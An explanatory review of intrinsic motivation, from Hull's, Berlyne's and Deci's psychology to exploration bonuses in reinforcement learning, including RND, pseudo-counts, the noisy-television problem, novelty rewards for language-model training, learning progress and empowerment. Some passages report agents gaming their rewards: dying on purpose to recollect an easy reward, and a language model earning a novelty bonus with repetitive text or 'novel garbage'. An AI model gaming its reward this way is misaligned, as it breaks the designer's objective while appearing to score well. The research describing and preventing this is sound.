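The simplest way to repair Hull's theory was to add more drives. Harlow and colleagues proposed a manipulation drive, and others added an activity drive because rats would learn a task for the chance to run in a wheel. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were hardly drives. They don't correspond to a deficit in the body, and they fade gradually instead of ending with an act like eating a meal. Exploring animals also seek out novelty, which should increase the exploratory drive, whereas Hull's theory implies that they explore to reduce it, and so to become bored.

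Berlyne kept more of Hull's framework but changed what the animal was trying to reduce. Some properties of a stimulus, such as brightness, depend on physical energy, and others depend on its links to benefit or harm. Berlyne called a third group *collative*, because an observer detects them by comparing things. A sound is novel compared with earlier sounds, surprising compared with what the listener expected, and incongruous compared with what surrounds it. Complexity is also collative, since it depends on how many parts a pattern has and how they differ. Berlyne saw that information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, could help measure these properties.

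In Berlyne's theory, things that arouse curiosity all create *conflict*, meaning that they set off several responses or interpretations that can't all prevail. Someone who sees a badly blurred photograph might take it for a dog, a chair or a coat. Berlyne treated this uncertainty as unpleasant and called the resulting state curiosity. *Specific exploration* is the search for the particular information that would end it. The reward comes from reducing curiosity, just as it comes from reducing a drive in Hull's theory.

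Berlyne and colleagues tested the idea by letting people press a key to replace a blurred picture. In preliminary results, a sharp version of the same picture was a better reward than a sharp picture of something else. The sharp version was most effective when the first picture was moderately blurred. Berlyne suggested that viewers could make out enough of a moderately blurred picture to form many competing guesses, but not enough to settle on one.

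A bored animal looks for stimulation from almost any source, which Berlyne called *diversive exploration*. The animal seeks a suitable level of novelty or complexity, which may be higher than the current level. Too little is boring and too much is unpleasant, so attractiveness first rises with novelty and then falls.

William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise found in 1957 that the amount of complexity an animal prefers can grow with experience. They put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. Vertical stripes are more complex to a running rat because they flicker past, while horizontal ones look almost constant. Rats that first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, but few switched the other way. In a second experiment, the choice was between horizontal stripes and plain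 walls. The rats moved toward the stripes, which were now the more complex option, so the direction of the stripes did not explain the first result. Dember and Earl proposed that a pattern becomes simpler to an animal as it grows familiar. An animal that always prefers something slightly more complex than it is used to will then keep moving on to more complex patterns.

Curiosity may not change in a single direction over a person's life. In 2025 Mary Whatley, Kou Murayama and colleagues compared adults aged 20 to 84. Older people tended to describe themselves as less curious in general, but curiosity about the answers to particular trivia questions rose with age from middle age onward. A questionnaire about general curiosity and a measure of the wish to close a specific gap in knowledge can therefore show opposite trends with age.

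### Competence and self-determination

White thought that exploring, handling things and being active all served *competence*, the ability to deal effectively with the environment. An infant that shakes a rattle, for example, discovers that it can make a noise. White called the underlying motive *effectance*. He thought it operated alongside hunger and thirst, filling "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis". Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) find an early form of the idea in Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the "pleasure of being a cause".

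In Berlyne's theory an explorer satisfies its curiosity, whereas in White's it becomes more competent. A child can satisfy its curiosity about a piano by watching someone else play, but has to play the piano itself to become more competent. Barto stresses the practical benefit of competence, because a child that has learned to grasp, lift and open things can later combine these skills to solve new problems.

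Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's (2000) broader theory of human motivation includes competence as one of three basic psychological needs, along with autonomy (acting from one's own choice) and relatedness (connection with other people). *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a chapter on Deci's work, describes these needs as the psychological equivalents of needs for food and water. Like Hull, Deci and Ryan start from a short list of universal needs, but theirs are not deficits that a physiologist could measure.

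### When payment reduces interest

In his best-known experiment, from 1971, Deci tested what happens when people are paid for something they already enjoy. Students worked on a puzzle made of blocks in three sessions. In the second session, half of them earned a dollar for each configuration they solved. In every session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and an observer timed how long each student kept working on the puzzle when free to do something else. Between the first session and the third, the average time fell from 248 to 199 seconds among students who had been paid and rose from 214 to 242 seconds among the others. This was weak evidence because each group had only 12 students.

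In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported a clearer result from a study of nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. The experimenters promised some of the children a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, these children spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for children who had received no certificate and 18% for children who had received one as a surprise. The reward had reduced the children's interest only when they expected it.

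Researchers still disagreed about how often this happens. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled about 100 experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do harm only under narrow and avoidable conditions. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 in 1999 and found that expected tangible rewards reliably reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting activity, while praise tended to increase it. Much of the dispute was about which experiments to combine. Both sides accepted that a promised prize for merely taking part can reduce later interest in an enjoyable task, and neither found the same harm with dull tasks. The effect is real, but it doesn't show that payment destroys motivation in general.

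The effect is hard to explain with a simple reinforcement learning model. Suppose an agent's reward is the sum of one reward for solving puzzles and another for money. When the money stops, its value estimates are still too high, so for a time it should work on puzzles more than it did before it was paid, not less. Deci and Ryan argue that people experience payment as control, which reduces their sense of autonomy, whereas they take praise as evidence that they are competent. To reproduce this, a model would need an intrinsic reward that depends on the agent's beliefs about why it is acting.

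### From motives to computations

Psychologists rarely stated these theories precisely enough to program. To make a robot seek "moderately novel" experiences, a programmer must first decide how to measure novelty. In 2007 the roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan classified the measures that researchers had tried or could try as rewards. *Knowledge-based* rewards depend on how an experience compares with what the agent knows or predicts. *Competence-based* rewards depend on how well the agent reaches goals it has set itself. *Morphological* rewards depend only on relations among the signals the agent is receiving, not on what it has learned. The psychological ideas correspond roughly to these types as follows:

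| Psychological idea | What the program can reward | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | A large error in the agent's prediction | Knowledge-based |
| Relief from uncertainty | A fall in uncertainty after an observation | Knowledge-based |
| Moderate novelty | A prediction error near a chosen middle level | Knowledge-based |
| Material the agent can still learn | A decrease in prediction error over time | Knowledge-based |
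| White's competence | Success, or improvement, at self-set goals | Competence-based |
| Patterns within a scene | Signals from several senses that change together | Morphological |

Small differences between these measures can produce very different behaviour. A robot watching a screen of random static can never predict the next image, so a reward for prediction error would keep it there indefinitely. A reward for *reducing* prediction error would soon run out, because the robot's predictions don't improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this second kind of reward in the early 1990s, giving a computational form to Dember and Earl's idea that animals move on from what they have already learned. Barto regards Schmidhuber's later theory, which bases curiosity on finding shorter descriptions of experience, as a modern descendant of Dember and Earl's.

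A robot with a knowledge-based reward might study the weather for years, while one with a competence-based reward would stop once it found that it couldn't change the weather. Like White, Barto gives priority to skills, and he treats predictions as useful mainly where they help an agent control something. The typology has no category for Deci and Ryan's other two needs, autonomy and relatedness, which are harder to express as quantities that an isolated agent could compute from its own experience.

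## Rewarding novelty and surprise

A large maze with a single reward at the exit gives a reinforcement learner almost nothing to learn from. Until the agent first reaches the exit, every reward is zero and no action looks better than any other. The occasional random actions of Q-learning will get it out of a small maze eventually, but hardly ever out of a large one. An *exploration bonus* is extra reward for states or actions that are new, surprising or informative. At each step the agent learns from

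r = e + βi

where e is the task's own reward, i is a bonus that the agent computes from its experience, and β sets the weight of the bonus. One family of bonuses pays for states the agent has rarely visited, and another pays for events it failed to predict.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken a given action in a given state. The bonus is 1 for an action the agent has tried once in that state, 0.5 after 4 tries, and 0.1 after 100. The agent's value estimates include the bonus like any other reward, so a corridor that leads to an unexplored room also becomes valuable, and the agent learns to go down it.

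The bonus uses a square root because an average over N samples is typically wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√N. The bonus therefore roughly matches how far the agent may be underestimating an action. In 2008 Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman used it in an algorithm with a provable limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. A bonus of 1/N shrinks much faster, giving 1, 0.25 and 0.01 for the same three counts. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus this small can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent may give up on a good action too early.

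Counting breaks down when the states are images. A video game can show so many different screens that an agent rarely sees exactly the same one twice, so nearly every screen counts as new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this with *pseudo-counts*. Their agent has a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens it has seen so far. The agent notes the probability of the current screen, ρ, lets the model learn from that screen, and notes the new probability, ρ′. One more sighting hardly changes the probability of a familiar screen but greatly raises that of an unfamiliar one. If the probabilities behaved like real frequencies, they would be ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving these two equations gives the pseudo-count:

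N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, a rise in probability from 0.25 to 0.40 gives a pseudo-count of 1, while a rise from 0.25 to 0.28 gives 6 (real probabilities are much smaller). Because the model treats similar screens alike, a screen can have a positive count before the agent has seen it.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the true count, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the true count, but a bonus mainly needs to rank states correctly. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the density model must learn more slowly as it gathers data. If it kept learning at a constant rate, the pseudo-counts would stop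 growing and the bonus would never disappear.

### Rewarding prediction error

In the second family of methods, the agent predicts what it will observe next and receives a bonus equal to the size of its error. It then trains its predictor on what it observed, so the bonus for an event shrinks as the event becomes familiar. This form of curiosity goes back to a 1991 paper by Schmidhuber.

Singh and colleagues used a simple surprise bonus in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell and a toy monkey. The agent received the bonus only for changes in light or sound. The bonus was proportional to 1 − P, where P was the probability the agent had assigned to the event. Turning on the light earned 0.9 units when the agent had given it a 10% chance, but only 0.05 units at 95%. Once the light had become that predictable, the agent moved on to events that were harder to bring about. The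 bonus returned if the light came on in an unfamiliar situation.

Predicting every pixel of an image is difficult, and most pixels don't matter to the agent. The *intrinsic curiosity module*, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore predicts a compressed description of the next image. A separate network learns this description by inferring from two successive images which action the agent took between them, so training does little to make it record anything the agent's actions don't affect. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the bonus as ‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s, a)‖², the squared distance between the actual description of the next state and the predicted one.

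*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduces RND, a novelty bonus that doesn't involve predicting the future. A target network, whose weights are random and never change, turns each screen into a list of meaningless numbers. A second network, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent encounters and tries to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, which works as a measure of novelty because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. In a test with handwritten digits, the predictor trained mostly on zeros and on a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new ones.

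RND has no formula for how fast its bonus should fade. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution instead of fixing them, which lets researchers calculate how the bonus converges.

A fading bonus is hard to learn from because it depends on the agent's history, which the state usually leaves out. The same room gives a large bonus on the first visit and almost none on the thousandth. Leaving hunger out of the state causes the same problem. Burda and colleagues reduced the problem by learning one value function for the bonus and another for the game's points. This also let them treat the end of a game differently for each. The return for points stops at "game over", while the return for novelty continues into the next game. An agent can therefore risk a dangerous jump toward a secret room, because if it dies, it loses only the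 time needed to get back there. If the return for points also continued, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of these bonuses was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in an underground pyramid. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most agents published by 2016 scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues' agent, which used pseudo-counts, learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

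Two years later, Burda and colleagues compared RND with two alternatives on six games with rare rewards. One agent had no bonus, and another received a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. These were the average final scores:

| Game | No bonus | Next-observation error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
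| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in three of the six games and little in the others. It was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In one long run, the agent visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

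These scores don't show that RND is a better bonus than pseudo-counts, because Burda and colleagues trained for almost 2 billion frames, about 20 times as many as Bellemare and colleagues used in their best run, which scored 6,600 points. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning agent. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, pseudo-counts did about as well as the newer methods, at around 5,000 points. Much of the apparent progress between 2016 and 2018 may therefore have come from better agents and longer training.

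Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the RND bonus alone. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21. In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a top score of 6,700. They scored because reaching a new room often required a key, and picking up a key earns points. But once a scoring action became familiar, they had no reason to repeat it, so their scores rose and fell. The result shows that a novelty bonus can replace a game's own reward when an agent must achieve something useful to reach new places. Game designers tend to build games this way to keep players interested, but other environments may not have this structure.

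The agent also rarely hit on the right strategy for using its keys. To finish the first level, it has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors, which means leaving easier doors shut. Opening an easy door earns points at once, and the bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for those points. A novelty bonus doesn't always help in simpler games either. When Metoyer calibrated three small key-and-door tasks in October 2026, a novelty bonus did no measurably better than the task's reward alone after a million steps. With only five runs per method, though, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

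### The noisy television

The agent that predicted the next observation scored 400 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, far less than the agent with no bonus. Burda and colleagues found that it kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so at a doorway the agent couldn't know whether one more step would leave it in the same room or take it into the other. The two rooms look completely different, so its prediction error there stayed high however much it practised.

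Researchers call the problem of the robot watching static the *noisy-television problem*. For example, suppose an agent predicts coin tosses, coded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and its bonus is the squared error. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the bonus stays at 0.25 on every toss. A new corridor might give a bonus of 1 on the first visit and half the previous bonus on each later visit. After two visits, the corridor's bonus is no larger than the coin's, so the agent does best to keep tossing. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted bonus is 2.5 for tossing the coin forever and about 1.8 for walking the corridor forever.

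An agent rewarded for prediction error does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more experience reduces it, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains no matter how much data the agent collects. Both contribute to prediction error, but only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to explore.

In another 2018 study, which Metoyer describes, Burda and other colleagues gave a curious agent such a television and let it change the channel. The agent's learning slowed drastically, but it sometimes still found the task's reward. Noise therefore seriously distracts a curious agent but doesn't always trap it, at least when there is another reward to find.

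Pathak's module solves part of the problem. If the agent can't affect the television, a description learned by guessing the agent's actions can leave out the static. This works less well when the agent holds the remote control, because a change on the screen then reveals which button it pressed. RND instead uses a target network that always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor can in principle learn that output. But each frame of static is a new image, so the bonus fades only once the predictor works well on static in general. Visit counts have the same weakness unless the density model treats all static as alike.

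Other methods try to measure the epistemic part directly. One trains several predictors and rewards the agent when they disagree. On the coin they all settle on 0.5, so the bonus disappears. Another estimates how noisy each observation is and subtracts that estimate from the prediction error. Hou and colleagues find that most remedies need strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data before they can filter out noise, and by then the agent has wasted much of its early exploration. They reward improvement in the predictor instead, and describe robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

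In the research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) doubts that a better bonus alone can solve this problem, arguing that every information-based reward can be satisfied indefinitely by some toy. Rewarding information about the current state of the world would let an agent ignore static, but a fair die provides about 1.8 nats (ln 6) of such information at every throw. Belikov proposes combining objectives that fail in different ways. For example, an agent that draws pictures might produce static if rewarded only for variety, or the same checkerboard every time if rewarded only for patterns in which one part predicts another. With both rewards, neither static nor the repeated checkerboard would receive the maximum.

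Belikov also suggests making the environment harsher. In the proposed predator-and-prey world, every action uses energy, and an agent that runs low moves weakly and unreliably. An agent that plays with a toy for too long loses the ability to control it and has to find food. Belikov plans to test this with a noisy television and a controllable toy but has not yet reported results. Belikov acknowledges that the combination of rewards could fail, because an agent might find a small set of behaviours that satisfies all the rewards and repeat it forever.

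### Novelty bonuses for language models

Since 2025 researchers have been trying these bonuses on language models. In this training, a model writes several solutions to each mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm makes the correct solutions more likely. The model can learn only from solutions it writes, and these tend to become more alike during training. Researchers measure the effect with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Training can improve a model's typical attempt without increasing the number of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists a wide range of remedies, including RND and rewards for solutions that differ in meaning.

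Counting is even harder for text than for images. *CDE* (2025) describes an attempt to sort solutions into bins by a numerical summary of their meaning and count the solutions in each bin. The summaries did not distinguish well between different ways of reasoning, so the method explored poorly.

In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate how often a model has reached a point in a text without keeping a tally. Each time the model reaches that point, the program tosses a coin, records +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the result from the text. Since the tosses are random, the network can at best learn their average. After one toss the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After 4 tosses the square is 1/4 on average, and after 100 tosses it is 1/100. Taking the square root gives 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the same bonuses as before. The network also makes similar predictions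 for similar texts, so it can estimate counts for passages it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues toss 20 coins at a time to reduce the effect of luck.

They added this bonus to two standard training algorithms, GRPO and DAPO, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Across six sets of problems, average pass@k rose from 65.8% to 67.4% with GRPO and from 66.9% to 69.0% with DAPO. The average accuracy of single attempts rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, an American competition. GRPO alone had reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 53.3% to 50.0%, and adding the bonus raised it to 60.0%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so this was a gain of three problems over GRPO alone. The bonus slightly lowered GRPO's pass@k on three of the six sets.

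Zhang and colleagues also had to prevent the model from earning the bonus with useless text. They filtered out rewards for repetition, unnecessary computer code and rare characters, and capped the bonus so that it couldn't outweigh the reward for a correct answer. *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only when the answer is correct, since there are endlessly many ways to be wrong. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) does the same, but measures novelty by how unlikely a correct solution is according to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. On a set of very hard problems, pass@32 was 23% before training, 29% after ordinary training and 36% with the bonus.

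*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It trained a model to answer questions by looking up documents, and gave the model extra reward for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. This bonus brought no gain over the plain reward, but the evidence is weak because a hardware conflict stopped the run after 700 of its 1,000 steps.

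The clearest warning comes from *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, October 2026), which added an RND bonus to the reward for correct answers. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, single-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 45.6% with ordinary training to 45.1%. The bonus also pushed performance on tests of general abilities, such as knowledge and following instructions, below the level of the original model. Punjwani and Goldblum's explanation is that the reward depends only on mathematics, so it neither reveals nor repairs any damage that the search for novelty does to the model's knowledge of other subjects. When they gave the bonus for wrong answers too, training became unstable because the model could earn reward by writing "novel garbage".

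Their solution uses two copies of the model, an explorer and a student. The explorer trains with the novelty bonus. A filter then selects its shortest correct solution to each problem and discards solutions that are too long or repetitive. The student learns from at most 500 of these solutions per round, then trains on correctness alone. Because it never receives the bonus, it can benefit from the explorer's discoveries without learning its bad habits. After four rounds, 51.8% of the student's single attempts were correct, and its pass@64 was 83.0%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary training. Ordinary training for four times as many steps reached only 47.3% on single attempts and 76.2% on pass@64.

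These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' gains. The two teams used different models, and Zhang and colleagues filtered and capped their bonus more heavily. Their main tests covered only mathematics and database queries, so those tests wouldn't have detected a loss of general knowledge.

### Bonuses that fade and novelty that lasts

Most of these bonuses are meant to be temporary. The designer wants points, correct answers or a way out of the maze, and rewards novelty only until the agent has found them. As the counts rise or the predictor improves, the bonus approaches zero, and the agent's policy then depends on the task's reward alone. If the novelty reward is lasting, the agent keeps seeking novelty after it has learned the task, which can conflict permanently with the designer's objective.

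A bonus intended for the first role can end up in the second. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected all the points it had learned to get, it often started to interact with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a rolling skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for these moments stays high because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

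Rescaling can have the same effect. Programmers often measure novelty relative to the other attempts in the same batch, as Zhang and colleagues do. Belikov notes that small differences then count as much as large ones did earlier, so the reward can persist even as the agent's behaviour becomes less varied. The bonus based on a frozen copy of the model also has no built-in tendency to fade, because the copy is never updated. Giving this bonus only for correct answers limits the harm.

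A bonus that fades with repeated visits can be a disadvantage when the world changes. An agent that has visited a place 100 times gets little bonus for going back, even if food may have appeared there since. A bonus that grows with the time since the last visit avoids this problem and never runs out. It resembles a drive more than a visit count, and it fits the behavior of Butler's monkeys, which opened the window more often the longer they had gone without anything to see.

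## Rewarding progress, control and self-chosen goals

An event can be new and surprising without teaching an agent anything. Some researchers therefore reward an agent for what it gains from an experience, such as better predictions or more control over what happens next. Others let the agent set its own goals, which raises the question of how it should choose them.

### Learning progress

*Learning progress* is the fall in an agent's prediction error over time. If a robot's average error in predicting where a ball will roll falls from 0.40 to 0.25, the robot's reward is 0.15. A television showing random static soon stops yielding reward, because the agent's predictions of it never improve.

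*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes how this reward replaced an earlier one. Schmidhuber's 1990 curious agents received reward in proportion to their prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with large errors would improve. In the 1991 version, a second network learned to predict how much the predictor would change, and the agent received reward for the expected change. The second network could learn that static caused little lasting change in the predictor, despite causing large errors.

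Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it observes and looks for shorter ways to describe it, much as Newton's law of gravity briefly describes many falling apples. The reward is the number of bits that each improvement saves. An agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to compress, and an agent facing static never finds a shorter description, so neither keeps earning reward. Berlyne had to assume that animals prefer a middle level of novelty, but here that preference follows from what the agent can still learn.

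What counts as progress depends on the learner. The digits of π look random, although a short program can produce them. An agent that looks only for statistical patterns will make no progress on them and will treat them like static. Similarly, an agent that follows measured progress may give up too early on skills that require long practice before any improvement shows.

Another difficulty arises when a robot can choose between several activities, as Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) explain in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. Suppose its prediction errors average 0.6 when it grips objects and 0.1 when it turns its head. If it switches from gripping to head-turning, its average error falls by 0.5, although it has learned nothing. Their algorithm therefore measures progress separately for each kind of situation. It starts with one region covering everything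 the robot can sense and do, and splits a region in two when it contains too many examples. Each region has its own predictor and error record. The robot usually chooses the action whose region has recently shown the most progress, and occasionally acts at random.

In one simulation, a two-wheeled robot tried to predict its distance from a toy that responded to sounds. Some pitches made the toy move randomly, and others made it jump to the robot. A third range made it stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot first concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump, because the result was easy to predict. It then moved on to those that made the toy stand still, and rarely used those that made it move randomly. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the distance to the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

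Oudeyer and colleagues also put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat, where it could look around, bite and bash. It usually tried biting in all directions before it discovered which toy it could bite. In 200 simulated runs based on data from the real robot, it always reached a period of reliable biting, and in 78% of runs it also reached a period of reliable bashing. Rewarding learning progress can therefore lead a robot to learn simple skills in a sensible order. The experiments don't show that this reward can support long plans, because the robot looked only one step ahead and the toys returned to rest after every action.

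### Empowerment

An agent can predict something perfectly without being able to influence it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, measure influence instead. *Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could transmit to its own later sensor readings. If the agent can observe the state directly, its empowerment over one step is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

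where A is the action and S′ is the next state. I is *mutual information*, the amount that the next state reveals about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions.

In a deterministic world, calculating empowerment amounts to counting the states an agent can reach. Suppose an agent in the middle of a grid can stay where it is or move in any of four directions, so that it can reach five different cells. If it chose each action with probability 1/5, the next cell would give log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the action, which is the most that any choice of probabilities can achieve. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall, which leaves three outcomes and 1.58 bits. If the floor were so slippery that every action led to a random cell, the agent's empowerment would be zero. Over two steps from the middle of a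 large grid, the agent can reach 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* states the general rule that, in a deterministic world, an agent that maximizes empowerment goes where it can reach the most future states within a set number of actions.

An agent doesn't have to act randomly to have empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum are used only to score the state, not to choose the agent's actions. Belikov describes an easier-to-train version that rewards the agent for the information its actual actions transmit, which does encourage it to vary what it does. Definitions also differ in how they treat feedback. Klyubin and colleagues mainly consider sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance, while *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment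 and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on what has happened so far.

Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment on balancing a pole on a moving cart, without rewarding the agent for keeping the pole up. The agent could push the cart left or right. For each state, they calculated where the pole would be after each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes. Once the pole has tilted too far, it will fall whatever the agent does, so the agent's empowerment is zero. A nearly upright pole can end up at many different angles, so empowerment is higher. An agent that always chose the push leading to the next state with the highest empowerment kept the pole balanced.

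The researchers specified no task, but they supplied the physics and measured outcomes only by the pole's angle. If they had measured the cart's position instead, the agent might have had little reason to keep the pole up.

Empowerment is appealing because it might replace a long list of drives. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives the examples of accumulating money, leading a gang and maintaining blood sugar, all of which increase what someone can do next. It also connects empowerment with Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which suggests that people can suffer mentally when stuck in situations where their actions make no difference.

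But the measure does not account for how useful the options are. A remote control that reliably selects any of 100 channels provides 6.64 bits, far more than the open grid, and this reward does not diminish over time. Belikov notes that an agent may stay in a small area if it can switch between many states there.

Rewards for control have also done poorly in a recent comparison. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) let the same kind of agent explore without a task under each of 24 intrinsic rewards, then tested whether the world model it had learned was good enough to perform tasks without further practice. Rewards based on prediction did best overall. Many rewards for control or for distinguishable skills beat random exploration when the agent had direct readings of its body's position and movement. Many of them brought no benefit in Craftax,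 a survival and crafting game that the agent saw as images. The best intrinsic reward of any kind in that game reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game's own reward. Keller and colleagues suspect that mutual information is too hard to estimate from images, so the weak results may be due to poor estimates more than to the idea of rewarding control.

### Practising the right goals

White's idea of competence concerns what an agent can achieve, which suggests giving it goals and measuring its success. Researchers call an agent *autotelic* if it sets its own goals. In the simplest design, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its current goal and 0 otherwise, and a separate rule selects the next goal. Many designs select goals on which the agent's success rate is changing, because an agent that always pursued the goal with the highest success rate would keep repeating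 what it already does well.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to a small language model in a text-based world. The model's goals ranged from picking up an object to growing a lion, which requires several earlier steps. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because something necessary was missing, and only about 25 involved growing carnivores. Choosing goals at random would therefore waste most of the agent's practice.

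In this system, a second copy of the language model estimates the agent's chance of success at each goal and compares it with an earlier estimate. A goal scores 0.3 whether its estimate has risen from 20% to 50% or fallen from 50% to 20%, so the agent also returns to skills it is forgetting. Because the copy represents similar goals in similar ways, an attempt at one also updates the estimates for the others.

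After 500,000 attempts in each of eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method that achieved at least 90% success in every category of possible goals without help from experts. An agent that tracked each goal separately never learned to grow carnivores. Another agent learned faster than the one using MAGELLAN, but its designers had already sorted the goals into groups and put all the impossible ones together. For new goals, MAGELLAN's estimates were off by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 53 for the method that tracked each goal separately. Estimating progress can thus replace much of a designer's knowledge about which goals are worth practising, although the agent still chose from a list that the researchers had written.

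### Gershman's subjective functions

Selecting goals by progress works, but that doesn't explain why progress should matter. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) treats the choice of a goal as a second decision problem on top of the usual one. In the lower problem, the agent pursues a goal state g and receives a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. In the upper problem, each action is the choice of a goal, and the state includes facts about the agent. Gershman calls the value function of the upper problem a *subjective function* because two agents in the same world can value the same goal differently.

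Gershman acknowledges that a single problem with a larger state could replace the two, just as hunger can count as part of the environment. Separating them lets the agent plan among far fewer states once it has a goal, but it may persist with a bad goal, as people also do.

Gershman's proposed value for a goal is its *expected prediction error*. At each step, the agent compares its estimate V̂ of the return with what happens next:

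δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

A positive δ means that things are going better than the agent expected. The value of a goal is the expected discounted sum of these errors:

U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

The reward terms in this sum add up to V, the true expected return. Every later estimate appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels out. Only the initial estimate remains:

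U = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

The value of a goal is therefore its true value minus the agent's estimate. This assumes the estimates stay within bounds and don't change while the agent adds up the errors.

Suppose an agent is two steps from the exit of a maze, γ is 0.9, and getting out gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The agent estimates values of 0.2 for the start, 0.5 for the corridor and 0.6 for the exit. Its prediction errors are then 0.25, 0.04 and 0.4, and their discounted sum is 0.61. This equals the true value of the start, 0.9² = 0.81, minus the agent's estimate of 0.2. Once the agent has learned the correct values, the sum is zero and it has a reason to try something else, whereas an agent that chose goals by their true value would keep selecting the nearest exit.

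The formula is hard to apply because the agent doesn't know V. If it did, it would correct V̂ and the difference would disappear. An agent whose estimates already used everything it knew would expect its errors to average zero. The formula is therefore most useful when the agent expects its policy to improve, so that V stands for what it could achieve with practice. The agent then needs a way to predict that improvement, such as the estimator Gaven and colleagues built. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and the paper reports no experiments.

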